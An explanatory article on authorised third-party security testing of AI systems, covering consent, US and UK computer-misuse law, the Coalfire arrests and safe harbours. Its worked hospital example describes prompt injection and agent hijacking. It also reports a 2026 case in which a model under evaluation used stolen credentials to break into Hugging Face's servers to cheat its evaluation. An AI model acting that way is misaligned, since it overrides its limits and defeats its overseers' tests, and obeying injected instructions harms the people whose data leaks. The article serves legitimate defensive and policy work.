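# Third-party security assessment of AI systems with the owner's consent

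## What a security assessment by consent involves

A security assessment of an AI system is a planned attempt to find its weaknesses and judge how serious they are. In a third-party assessment, people from outside the owner's organisation do the work. Whoever has authority over the system must first consent to acts, such as getting past a login or extracting other people's data, that could otherwise count as unlawful access. The practice is older than today's AI, as companies have long hired outsiders to break into their networks and explain how they did it, a service known as penetration testing.

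*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes three assessment methods. Testing means running the system under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination means reading policies, configurations and logs. Interviewing means talking to the people who run the system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide for US federal agencies long before today's AI chatbots, but most of its procedure also applies to AI systems. The main complication is that an AI product usually involves several companies.

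### The system under test and the parties behind it

A model is a trained network with its weights, the numbers set during training. An AI system is what people use, and it combines a model with instructions, tools, data, filters, accounts and hosting. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that one model can underpin many systems with different risks. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that puts a system into use is the deployer. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, but many deployers build on a model they buy from another company.

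The example from here on is an invented hospital with an appointment assistant that reads patients' messages and books visits in the hospital's calendar. The hospital pays a model company for access to the underlying model, and a cloud company hosts the assistant.

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Deployer | The assistant's instructions, the tools and accounts it can use, the stored messages, the calendar, the decision to switch the assistant off |
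| Model company | Developer | The weights, the training, the refusals trained into the model, the terms on which customers may use it |
| Cloud company | Host | The servers and network, and the barriers between one customer's data and another's |
| Patients | Users | Only what they write, though much of the data concerns them |

The owner is the party with legal and practical control over the component under test. The assistant has three such parties, so it has no single owner.

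Suppose somebody sends the assistant a message with a buried instruction to copy out other patients' messages. This is prompt injection, where text arrives as data and the model treats it as a command. Whether it works depends on whether the model follows the instruction, and on whether the hospital lets the assistant's account open every patient's messages or only those of the person writing. A test of the model alone would miss the hospital's access settings.

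### Neighbouring kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Hurel and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model could automate cyberattacks or help with weapons development. The hospital instead wants to know what an attacker could do to its assistant or through it. A model that is poor at hacking could still be used in an assistant that leaks every message it can read.

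The two kinds of work overlap in the testing of safeguards, the refusals and filters that should stop misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups in cybersecurity and biosafety tested the company's models with and without safety measures. The tests without them probe the models' underlying capability, and comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of how effective the safeguards are. Deliberately attacking safeguards is called red teaming, though many writers use the term for any adversarial test.

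A compliance audit checks against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires conformity assessments for AI systems in high-risk uses. Penetration testers also look for failures nobody listed and combine small weaknesses into a large one. The hospital's assistant could pass every item on a checklist and still obey buried instructions if whoever wrote the list had not thought of them. The two kinds of assessment can overlap, and Brundage and colleagues want audits of the most advanced developers to include adversarial testing.

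An unsolicited probe may differ from an authorised test only in lacking the owner's permission. The same person could type the same message into the same assistant in both cases. An authorised test can still surprise the staff. In what Scarfone and colleagues call covert testing, upper management has agreed to the test, but the organisation's IT staff do not know it is under way. Some organisations appoint a trusted go-between so that staff can check whether an alarm comes from the testers before responding to it as a real attack.

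### Before release and in use

The hospital's case involves two releases that are easy to confuse. The model company first releases its model to customers, and the hospital later, perhaps much later, opens the assistant to patients.

Evaluators who test the model before the first of these dates typically work on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. They can catch a fault before any customer depends on the model, but the hospital's instructions, accounts and calendar do not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

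Testing the assistant while it is in use covers all the parts together, but it means working near real patients. Scarfone and colleagues warn that any direct contact with a live system can halt it unexpectedly, and they suggest testing outside busy hours or on a duplicate. For the hospital, the obvious choice is a duplicate filled with fictitious patients, provided it has the same settings as the original.

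Neither kind of test stays valid for long. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that third-party assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) were one-offs, and that companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to check again. A hospital that tested its assistant in March could find in April that the model company had changed the underlying model.

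### One engagement from request to publication

An engagement begins when the hospital approaches a security firm or an evaluator proposes a test. This first exchange should produce a question precise enough to answer, such as whether someone who writes in as a patient can read another patient's messages or cancel another patient's visit, rather than just whether the assistant is secure.

The next step is authorisation, which produces a signed document. Scarfone and colleagues make outside assessors responsible for ensuring that the right people have granted authority, and for keeping a signed copy of the assessment plan. The hospital's signature may not be enough, because if part of a system sits on another company's network, that network's owner must usually consent in writing too. In this example, that owner is the cloud company. Their guide also suggests a memorandum of a page or two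 that testers can show to staff who ask what they are doing.

The signed permission applies to a specific scope, so in practice the parties agree on the two together. The scope lists the systems, methods, accounts, data and dates that the permission covers. It should also name what is off limits; Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database too important to risk. The parties also agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints they establish before a security test starts. These rules cover matters such as whom to call if something breaks and what happens to any patient data the testers come across. The resulting assessment plan protects both sides, because the hospital knows what will happen to its system and the testers can prove that they had permission.

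The owners then provide access, which can range from seeing only the assistant's replies to inspecting the model's internals. By the end of this stage, the testers have working accounts and somewhere to use them. Scarfone and colleagues want each tester to have a separate account, so that the organisation can monitor what each one does and close the accounts afterwards. The hospital's testers would need at least two fictitious patients to test whether one can reach the other's messages.

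Testing produces a log of what the testers did and a set of confirmed findings. Confirmation can take most of the effort. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the architecture, and the team later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because of other protections. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted content redirects the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems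 the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Testers who examined only the conventional software, or only the model, could well have missed this attack.

In their report, the assessors identify the causes of their findings and make recommendations. Scarfone and colleagues ask for root causes, which may lie in an organisation's procedures as much as in its software. In the hospital's case, the assessors also have to identify which party can address each cause. If the assistant's account can open every patient's messages, the hospital can restrict its access. If the model follows hidden instructions that it should ignore, the hospital can add a filter, but only the model company can retrain the model.

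Repair therefore ends with either a changed system or a deliberate decision to leave the weakness in place for a while. Scarfone and colleagues list further testing, where needed to validate the repair, among the assessors' duties. An attack on an AI system may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers need to repeat it enough times to rule out luck. If an attack succeeds half the time, a single retest would fail half the time even without a repair. Ten failures in a row would happen by luck about once in a thousand, assuming that the attempts are independent. The testers should end the retest by stating how many times they tried the attack and what happened.

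Publication is the last stage and the one outsiders depend on most. It may result in a full report, a summary or nothing, often depending on the contract. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, what an assessor discovers through an unreleased model is confidential. Brundage and colleagues found public reporting sparse and inconsistent across the industry. Developers' system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, sometimes did not name the evaluators.

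### Who carries out the tests

The hospital would most likely hire a commercial security firm, ideally one with people who know both networks and language models. Some firms specialise in AI, such as Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models.

Non-profit evaluators mostly study the models themselves. METR measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and SecureBio examines models' abilities in biology. Their work affects the hospital indirectly, through what the model company learns and publishes.

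Government institutes also work mainly with developers. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and NIST says it has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security issues in their systems.

Individual researchers, many of them academics, make up the rest. They commonly have only an ordinary customer's access, as do most evaluators of frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

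Giving outside testers access carries risk. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to vet them for skill, experience and integrity, and to ask them to accept some of the liability for damage.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, most discussion of consent concerned evaluators seeking access to systems. That summer, a model under evaluation at OpenAI used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the model was looking for secret information that would help it cheat the evaluation. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the intrusion, whatever permission covered the test.

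The incident also raised doubts about what outside evaluators had been able to see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the remedy it proposes, but its point about timing holds regardless.

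In September the heads of several developers promised embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. The same month, six technology companies pledged in a White House accord to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. More than 100 people from the field signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the access was much narrower than the company had promised two months earlier.

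## Authorisation: who can agree to a test

An authorisation is valid only if someone with authority over the target gives it before the test, for stated acts and knowing the risks, and can withdraw it. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

Authorisation must come before the test, and this is the easiest condition to check. If the hospital's director reads the testers' report in June and thanks them, she has not authorised what they did in May. She may choose not to complain, but the testers then depend on her goodwill, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

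The person who authorises a test must have the power to commit the organisation, and the organisation must control the target. For example, a ward manager cannot sign for a hospital. The hospital's director can, but her signature does not give the testers any rights over its cloud provider's servers.

The permission must also specify which acts are allowed. A request to "test our assistant" leaves unclear whether the testers may read stored messages, cancel a visit or try to break into the underlying server, and a tester who guesses wrong cannot show that the act was permitted. Whether the person giving permission understood the risks probably matters less to the legality of the test than to disputes afterwards. A director who did not know that a test could freeze the booking calendar has most likely still given permission, but she will dispute the bill for the damage.

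The hospital must also be able to stop the test at any moment, and testers who carry on after that are in much the same position as intruders. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to what it was doing with their accounts.

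### What the law attaches to permission

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's note on the leading case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Act creates criminal and civil liability for anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they have no right to obtain or alter. A tester without valid permission therefore risks both prosecution and a lawsuit.

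Lawyers disagreed about how far that definition reached until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* in 2021. Van Buren was a police officer who used his valid login to a police database to look someone up for money. The Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not cover obtaining information for an improper purpose if the user is otherwise authorised to access it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to him, such as files, folders or databases. Project DisCo's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett calling this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry".

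Some of the gates around the hospital's assistant are easy to identify. A real patient's password is a gate that is down, so a tester logged in as a fictitious patient needs the hospital's permission to guess it and get in. It is harder to say whether prompt injection gets past a gate that is down. Suppose the assistant's account can open every patient's messages, and the assistant reveals them in response to a hidden instruction. The tester has met no technical barrier, so a defence lawyer could argue that the gate was up. A prosecutor could answer that everybody knows one patient's messages are off limits to another, and that the tester tricked the assistant to get round that rule.

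The Court left room for both arguments. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that Barrett cited the legal scholar Orin Kerr five times but did not adopt his view that only technical limits should count as gates. Limits in a contract or policy may therefore count. The digital-rights group EFF found this reservation odd because most of the opinion seems to require defeating a technological limit. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that this and other cases had not fully dispelled independent researchers' fears. A tester with the hospital's written permission does not need to resolve this question, at least for the hospital's own data.

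The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is more explicit about whose permission counts. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that kind of access to the program or data and no consent from anyone who does. Consent is therefore specific to a kind of access and to particular programs or data. The tester needs consent from whoever has the right to control that access, which may not be the company that commissioned the test.

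Testers with good intentions still need that consent. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that unauthorised access is an offence under the Act even when its purpose is defensive. The CyberUp Campaign, which reports his evidence in *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026), lobbies to change the law, but ministers have in effect conceded that the offence covers defensive work. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised researchers a statutory defence (one written into the law) if they met certain safeguards.

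A year later Parliament had still not passed it. In February 2026 the official opposition proposed a clause, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), that would make the government review the need for such a defence within twelve months of a new cyber security law. In May the government announced in the King's Speech that it would update the Act, and DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) lists new police powers as part of the same plan. The government plans to make these changes through a National Security Bill. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, still called the bill forthcoming on 3 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, the government's announcement of measures meant for the bill gave no timetable. The similarly named bill in UK Parliament's *National Security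 (State Threats) Bill* (2026), introduced in June, is a separate measure on bodies involved in threats from foreign powers.

The defence may be narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes the plan as of May 2026, citing unnamed people briefed by officials. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems by British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, in a sector that employs nearly 70,000. They would have to do the work in person and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. The proposal did not address whether a test by an AI agent could qualify. The Home Office said it was still refining its plans.

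If that version became law, it would hardly help someone who probed the hospital's assistant without permission. Sending a hidden instruction goes well beyond scanning, and a researcher who had to stop at the first sign of a weakness could not find out how often the attack works. The reform would change little for a tester who has consent from the right person, because their access is already authorised. Owners can also avoid the problem, without any action by Parliament, by adopting policies that give good-faith researchers permission in advance.

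### Whether the owner's consent is enough

The hospital's director might think that she can approve the test alone. Her reasoning would go like this:

1. An owner may permit access to its own system.
2. The assistant is the hospital's system.
3. The test touches nothing else.

If all three premises are true, the test is authorised. The first is hard to dispute. It is consistent with section 17 of the UK Act, and although a government may have powers to test without an owner's consent, these do not reduce the owner's right to agree. An owner's permission cannot make lawful what another law forbids, but this only limits what the permission achieves and does not make the premise false.

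The second premise holds for only some parts of the assistant. The hospital wrote the assistant's instructions, chose its tools and set up its accounts, so it can permit attacks on all of those. It can let testers read and change calendar entries. It can also accept that the assistant may be out of service for an afternoon, which would make it harder for patients to book.

Every message the testers send to the assistant also reaches the model company's service, which the hospital uses under a contract. Developers' terms often restrict this kind of testing. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at harmful output unless Anthropic had authorised it beforehand. A hospital that has accepted such terms cannot waive them for its testers.

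A breach could stop the assistant working for every patient, because the model company might notice a burst of hostile messages from the hospital's account and suspend it. *Van Buren* left open whether breaking the terms could also be a crime in the United States. The hospital can avoid both problems by asking the model company for written permission that names the accounts the testers will use.

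The model company can allow people to attack the refusals it trained into the model or to try to extract the weights, but it has no right to give anyone access to the hospital's records.

The cloud company is usually the easiest of the three, because large hosts give some permission in advance. Amazon Web Services has for years let customers run security tests on their own resources without asking first, as long as they keep to a published list of services. That permission has not covered the company's underlying infrastructure or flooding a service with traffic. The hospital's testers could therefore examine the server the hospital rents, but not try to break through the barrier between the hospital's data and another customer's. Hosts and developers revise these rules, so testers should save a dated copy of the version in force when the test begins.

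It is easy to lose track of whose consent is meant. In its summary of public comments on outside access to AI, NTIA cites a proposal from researchers at Stanford. One footnote describes the proposal as access "mediated by provider consent", while another, citing the same pages of their comment, has "deployer consent" instead. For the hospital's assistant, the provider and the deployer could be two different companies.

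Sorting the test by act shows who has to agree to what:

| Act during the test | Who has to permit it |
|---|---|
| Sending the assistant messages with buried instructions | The hospital, and the model company if its terms restrict such attacks |
| Opening a fictitious patient's messages or cancelling that patient's visit | The hospital |
| Opening a real patient's messages | The hospital, within the law on patient data |
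| Trying to extract the model's weights | The model company |
| Trying to get from the hospital's server into the host's own infrastructure | The cloud company |
| Flooding the assistant with traffic | The hospital, the model company and the cloud company |

The director's third premise, that the test touches nothing else, is a prediction. Testers attack the assistant partly to learn how far an intruder could get from it, so nobody knows at signing exactly what the test will reach. A hidden instruction might lead the assistant to email a real patient or send a request to an outside laboratory's booking system. In the summer of 2026, a model under evaluation at OpenAI reached the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test.

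The hospital can do much to make the premise true. If it runs the test on a duplicate that contains only fictitious patient records and has no connection to outside booking or email systems, the test should affect little beyond the model company's service and the computing capacity the hospital rents from its host. Testing a duplicate reveals less about the live system, though, and a hospital that tests the live system has to deal with the messages stored there.

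Those messages concern people who have not signed anything. Under computer-misuse law, the hospital can probably permit access to the messages, since it has the right to control who opens its records. Privacy law imposes separate conditions. A US hospital would usually need a contract with the testing firm under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, before the firm handled identifiable records. A UK hospital would need a lawful basis under data-protection law for letting the testers see patients' data, and a contract that limits what they do with it.

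Neither country's law requires each patient's consent in every case. The hospital has power over patients' data and owes them duties in how it uses that power, but it would be a stretch to say it consents on their behalf. NTIA identifies three main risks of outside access: legal liability for researchers, loss of secrets or weakened safeguards for companies, and loss of privacy for the people whose data the system holds. Researchers and companies can protect their own interests when they negotiate a test, but patients take no part in the negotiation. That is a good reason for testers to collect as little patient data as possible and to obscure whatever they have to keep. NTIA describes both as usual practice among researchers.

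The director's argument therefore needs amending. Each party may permit acts on what it controls, and the test is authorised as far as their combined permissions extend. She may still think it overcautious to seek two companies' agreement to a test that everybody would welcome. The case of two security testers in Iowa shows what can happen when a body with some claim to the target has not agreed.

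### The Coalfire case

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, the arm of state government that runs the courts, hired a Colorado company called Coalfire Labs to test the security of its computer systems and buildings. The two testers recall in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the client authorised physical testing at five locations. According to Briefly's digest of press coverage, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, they had written authorisation, and the rules of engagement allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking, as long as they did no significant damage.

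On 11 September 2019, the testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. Deputies arrived, and the two men showed their papers. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement from the testers' side of the later lawsuit.

Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work. Officers arrested both men. They spent about 20 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail, charged with felony burglary and possession of burglary tools.

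Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and then dropped them. KHAK's *Charges Dropped in Iowa Courthouse Break-ins*, a local radio report, blamed the incident on "a simple miscommunication". That explanation seems too kind, because Leonard had the papers in front of him and disputed the state's power to issue them. Reason reports that he kept calling the testers' actions illegal even as the case against them was being dropped.

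The client did little to defend the testers either. Soon after the arrests, Iowa's court administration said it had not intended or expected anyone to force entry into a building, although the rules of engagement allowed the testers to pick locks. State legislators were also furious, and Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff* reports that they made accusations against the judicial officials who had arranged the test.

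DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation. The case ended on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, when the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 to drop it. Diaz notes that the settlement has no confidentiality clause because a government body is a party to it. The testers said the settlement confirmed that their work had been authorised from the start. The payment suggests that the county doubted it would win, but a settlement is an agreement between the parties, so it cannot establish whether a state body may authorise a break-in at a county courthouse.

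The testers had prior written permission for stated acts, as a valid authorisation requires. The weak point was the state's authority to give that permission, because its courts used a building that a county official claimed to control. The hospital has a similar relationship with its cloud company. If nobody has told the company's security staff about a test, they may mistake it for an intrusion and cut the hospital off or call the police. The hospital's letter may mean as little to them as the state's letter did to Leonard.

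The obvious precaution is to tell someone senior at every body with a plausible claim to the target, and to get that person's signature where possible. The test can still surprise the rest of the staff. For example, the judicial branch could have told the sheriff and asked him not to tell his deputies.

### What a letter of authorisation should contain

A letter of authorisation is the short document that testers can show to anyone who challenges them. The contract and the rules of engagement hold the detail, but a night-shift engineer at the cloud company won't read forty pages. For the test of the appointment assistant, the letter should contain:

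- The name, position and signature of the person who commits the hospital, with a line on where that person's power to do so comes from, such as a decision of the board.
- The components under test and the party that controls each one. The hospital should attach written consent from the model company and the cloud company, or dated copies of any published policy on which it relies instead.
- The names of the testers and their firm, and the accounts and network addresses from which they will work. If AI agents will carry out part of the test, the letter should identify them and the person who answers for them.
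- The permitted acts, in plain verbs: send messages with buried instructions, open the messages of two fictitious patients, cancel those patients' visits.
- The dates and hours of the test, with the time zone.
- The risks that the hospital has accepted, for example that the assistant may stop working or that a real patient's message may appear on a tester's screen, and who pays if something breaks.
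- The contract under which the testers may see patient data, and what they must do if they come across any.
- Two people who can confirm the letter at any hour while the test is running. A stranger should be able to reach them through the hospital's public switchboard, since anyone who forges a letter can also put a false telephone number on it.
- Who may stop the test, how they will reach the testers, and how soon the testers must confirm that they have stopped.

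The testers should check the letter as carefully as a suspicious sheriff would. Before the test starts, someone from the testing firm should phone each signatory and ask what they think they have agreed to. If Coalfire and the court administration had talked through the plan, they would probably have discovered before the testers reached the courthouse that the client did not expect a forced entry.

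## Standing permission: disclosure policies, bounties and safe harbours

A letter of authorisation works when the owner knows who the testers are. Many people who find weaknesses are strangers to the owner, such as a student who tests hospital websites. The owner can permit their work by publishing a standing permission, which allows anyone who follows its rules to test. Nobody signs anything, so the published terms must make clear which systems people may test, what they may do and where to send a report.

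### What the owner promises

In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an owner tells outsiders where to report a weakness and how it will handle the report. Some owners also invite people to test their systems. Others publish little more than an email address for reports, which does not give anyone permission to look for weaknesses.

A bug bounty is a disclosure programme in which the organisation pays people whose reports meet set conditions. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, includes this type of programme in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*.

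A safe harbour is an owner's promise to treat research that follows its rules as authorised and not to take legal action over it. GitHub, which hosts software code, also promises not to notify the police about accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty rules.

Owners can combine these promises or make them separately. Under the *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for instance, a researcher who reports a flaw while the paid programme is paused gets no money but can still rely on the safe harbour.

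| Arrangement | What the owner promises | To whom | Does it cover faulty model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | To receive reports and deal with them | Anyone who finds a weakness | Only if the owner includes it; most policies concern software flaws |
| Bug bounty | To pay for reports that qualify | Anyone eligible, or invited researchers only | Sometimes, often through a separate programme |
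| Safe harbour | To treat the research as authorised and take no legal action | Researchers who keep to the rules | Often not, unless the owner adds AI research explicitly |

Suppose the student discovers that anyone can open the assistant's settings page without a password. That is an ordinary software flaw that almost any disclosure policy would cover. If she instead finds that the assistant offers later appointments to patients with foreign names, she has found faulty model behaviour without breaking into anything, and a security policy may not protect her work.

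### The case for protecting AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found this gap in most of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. The companies' terms prohibited much of what researchers do to find faulty behaviour, including jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

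A company that catches someone breaking its terms can close their account, often without giving a reason. Researchers need those accounts for their other work too, so some choose safer subjects or share their results only with close colleagues. People with bad intentions have less to lose and carry on, so the terms may discourage researchers who would report a weakness more than they discourage attackers.

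To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research. The authors describe only one case, in which Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist's account after he showed that its system reproduced other people's work. They withhold most of the others to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check how common such suspensions were. They also admit that they drew on conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research, which leaves out anyone the companies' terms had deterred.

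Their remedy has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who keep to its disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorised under US computer-misuse law and waive the terms that forbid it. If somebody else sued them, it would say publicly that they had acted in good faith. The authors insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved that power, so researchers had to rely on a promise that the company could interpret as it liked.

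This protection would cover only civil claims, since a company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some places, asking an image generator for certain illegal pictures is a crime whatever the purpose.

A company that has promised not to sue a researcher could still end a project by closing the researcher's account. The paper therefore also proposes a technical safe harbour, under which the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The company would also hear appeals and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. For a researcher with a month of tests left to run, this may matter more than protection from an unlikely lawsuit.

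More than 350 people soon signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its limits unclear. When they emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research, they got no answer.

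### Whether attackers could claim the same protection

Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can type the same request as a researcher testing whether the model refuses. If the developer notices, both can say they were doing research. Longpre and colleagues raise this objection on the developers' behalf.

Their first answer is a set of conduct rules. Researchers would have to test only the permitted systems, promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Anyone who broke these rules or the law would have no protection.

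The second answer is that safe harbour protection would be decided after the fact, based on what people did. An attacker could not obtain immunity in advance by calling himself a researcher, and the company could still investigate him and take him to court.

The authors also sketch a scheme in which researchers would register before they start, giving their names, affiliations, account keys, timetable and the sensitive subjects they meant to test. If the company's filters flagged an account, its staff could look for a matching registration and suspend the account if there was none. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, and would be accountable for any misuse through the accounts they had approved.

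These replies are convincing on lawsuits, because a developer that waits to see how someone behaves can still sue later. They are less convincing on leaving accounts open, because an attacker can collect answers for another week and no later review can take them back. Registration reduces that risk, but one of the proposed tests is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised institution, and a student who works alone might fail it. The authors complain elsewhere that companies favour researchers with connections, but their scheme could bring back some of that favouritism. They acknowledge that the counterarguments deserve fuller treatment and more evidence.

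### Reporting a flaw that many systems share

A researcher with permission to test an AI system still has to know whom to tell about a flaw. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that penetration testers had standard rules for disclosure, while he usually wrote a paper about an AI flaw and posted it online. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports his example of a flaw in a model that other companies use through the developer's service. The flaw affects every company that has built on the model, and he did not know which of them to contact.

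The hospital could face this problem too. If a buried instruction works on its assistant because of the underlying model, it may also work on assistants at other hospitals that the student doesn't know about.

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would fill in a standard report identifying the system, the time of the test, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For faulty outputs, they would also report how often the output appears, so that the developer could tell a rare accident from a regular failure.

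Developers would in turn set up a reporting channel with a safe harbour and an option to report anonymously. Most bounties that included AI systems covered only security flaws, and the authors want developers to offer "flaw bounties" that also cover safety and trustworthiness. The student might then earn a reward for reporting that patients with foreign names were given later appointments.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them to everyone affected, including developers, hosts and the companies that build products on a model. It would tell the public after a delay. The student would then not have to trace the other hospitals herself. But the center would also hold details of many unrepaired flaws in one place, which would make it a target for attackers.

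Some of the proposal's authors have a commercial interest in it. Cohen and Sherrets, who wrote *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, are co-authors of the proposal and work for HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations. But they also have relevant experience to draw on, because HackerOne has already supported a flaw bounty at Anthropic.

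### Where protection stands

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so the computer's owner can still sue, and a state prosecutor can still bring charges under state law.

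It also leaves much AI research in doubt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the company had asked the department for guidance and turned to industry when it received none. The student's discovery about foreign names shows the difficulty, since a booking assistant can be biased without having a security flaw.

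The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and a 2023 petition sought an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, after the Copyright Office advised that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access rather than from the ban on breaking locks. This gave some reassurance to researchers who feared a copyright claim, but they still depended on the developers' terms.

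HackerOne (2026) then launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, adding to an older safe harbour for ordinary security research. An owner that adopts the new one recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, grants a limited exemption from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party pursues them. In its guidance to customers, HackerOne adds that an owner should not decide alone what counts as good faith and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. Both points address complaints that Longpre and colleagues had made two years earlier. The announcement includes no promise to keep researchers' accounts open, although the exemption from the terms should make a suspension harder to justify.

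The text covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the hospital adopted it, the student could send the assistant hidden instructions without fear of being sued by the hospital, but the model company would have made her no such promise.

Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, covers people who test information systems solely to find and report vulnerabilities. They may do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and must not copy out or delete data. Anthropic asks them to coordinate the timing of publication but says it supports their right to publish. The policy helps someone who finds a vulnerability in the company's servers more than someone who studies the model's behaviour.

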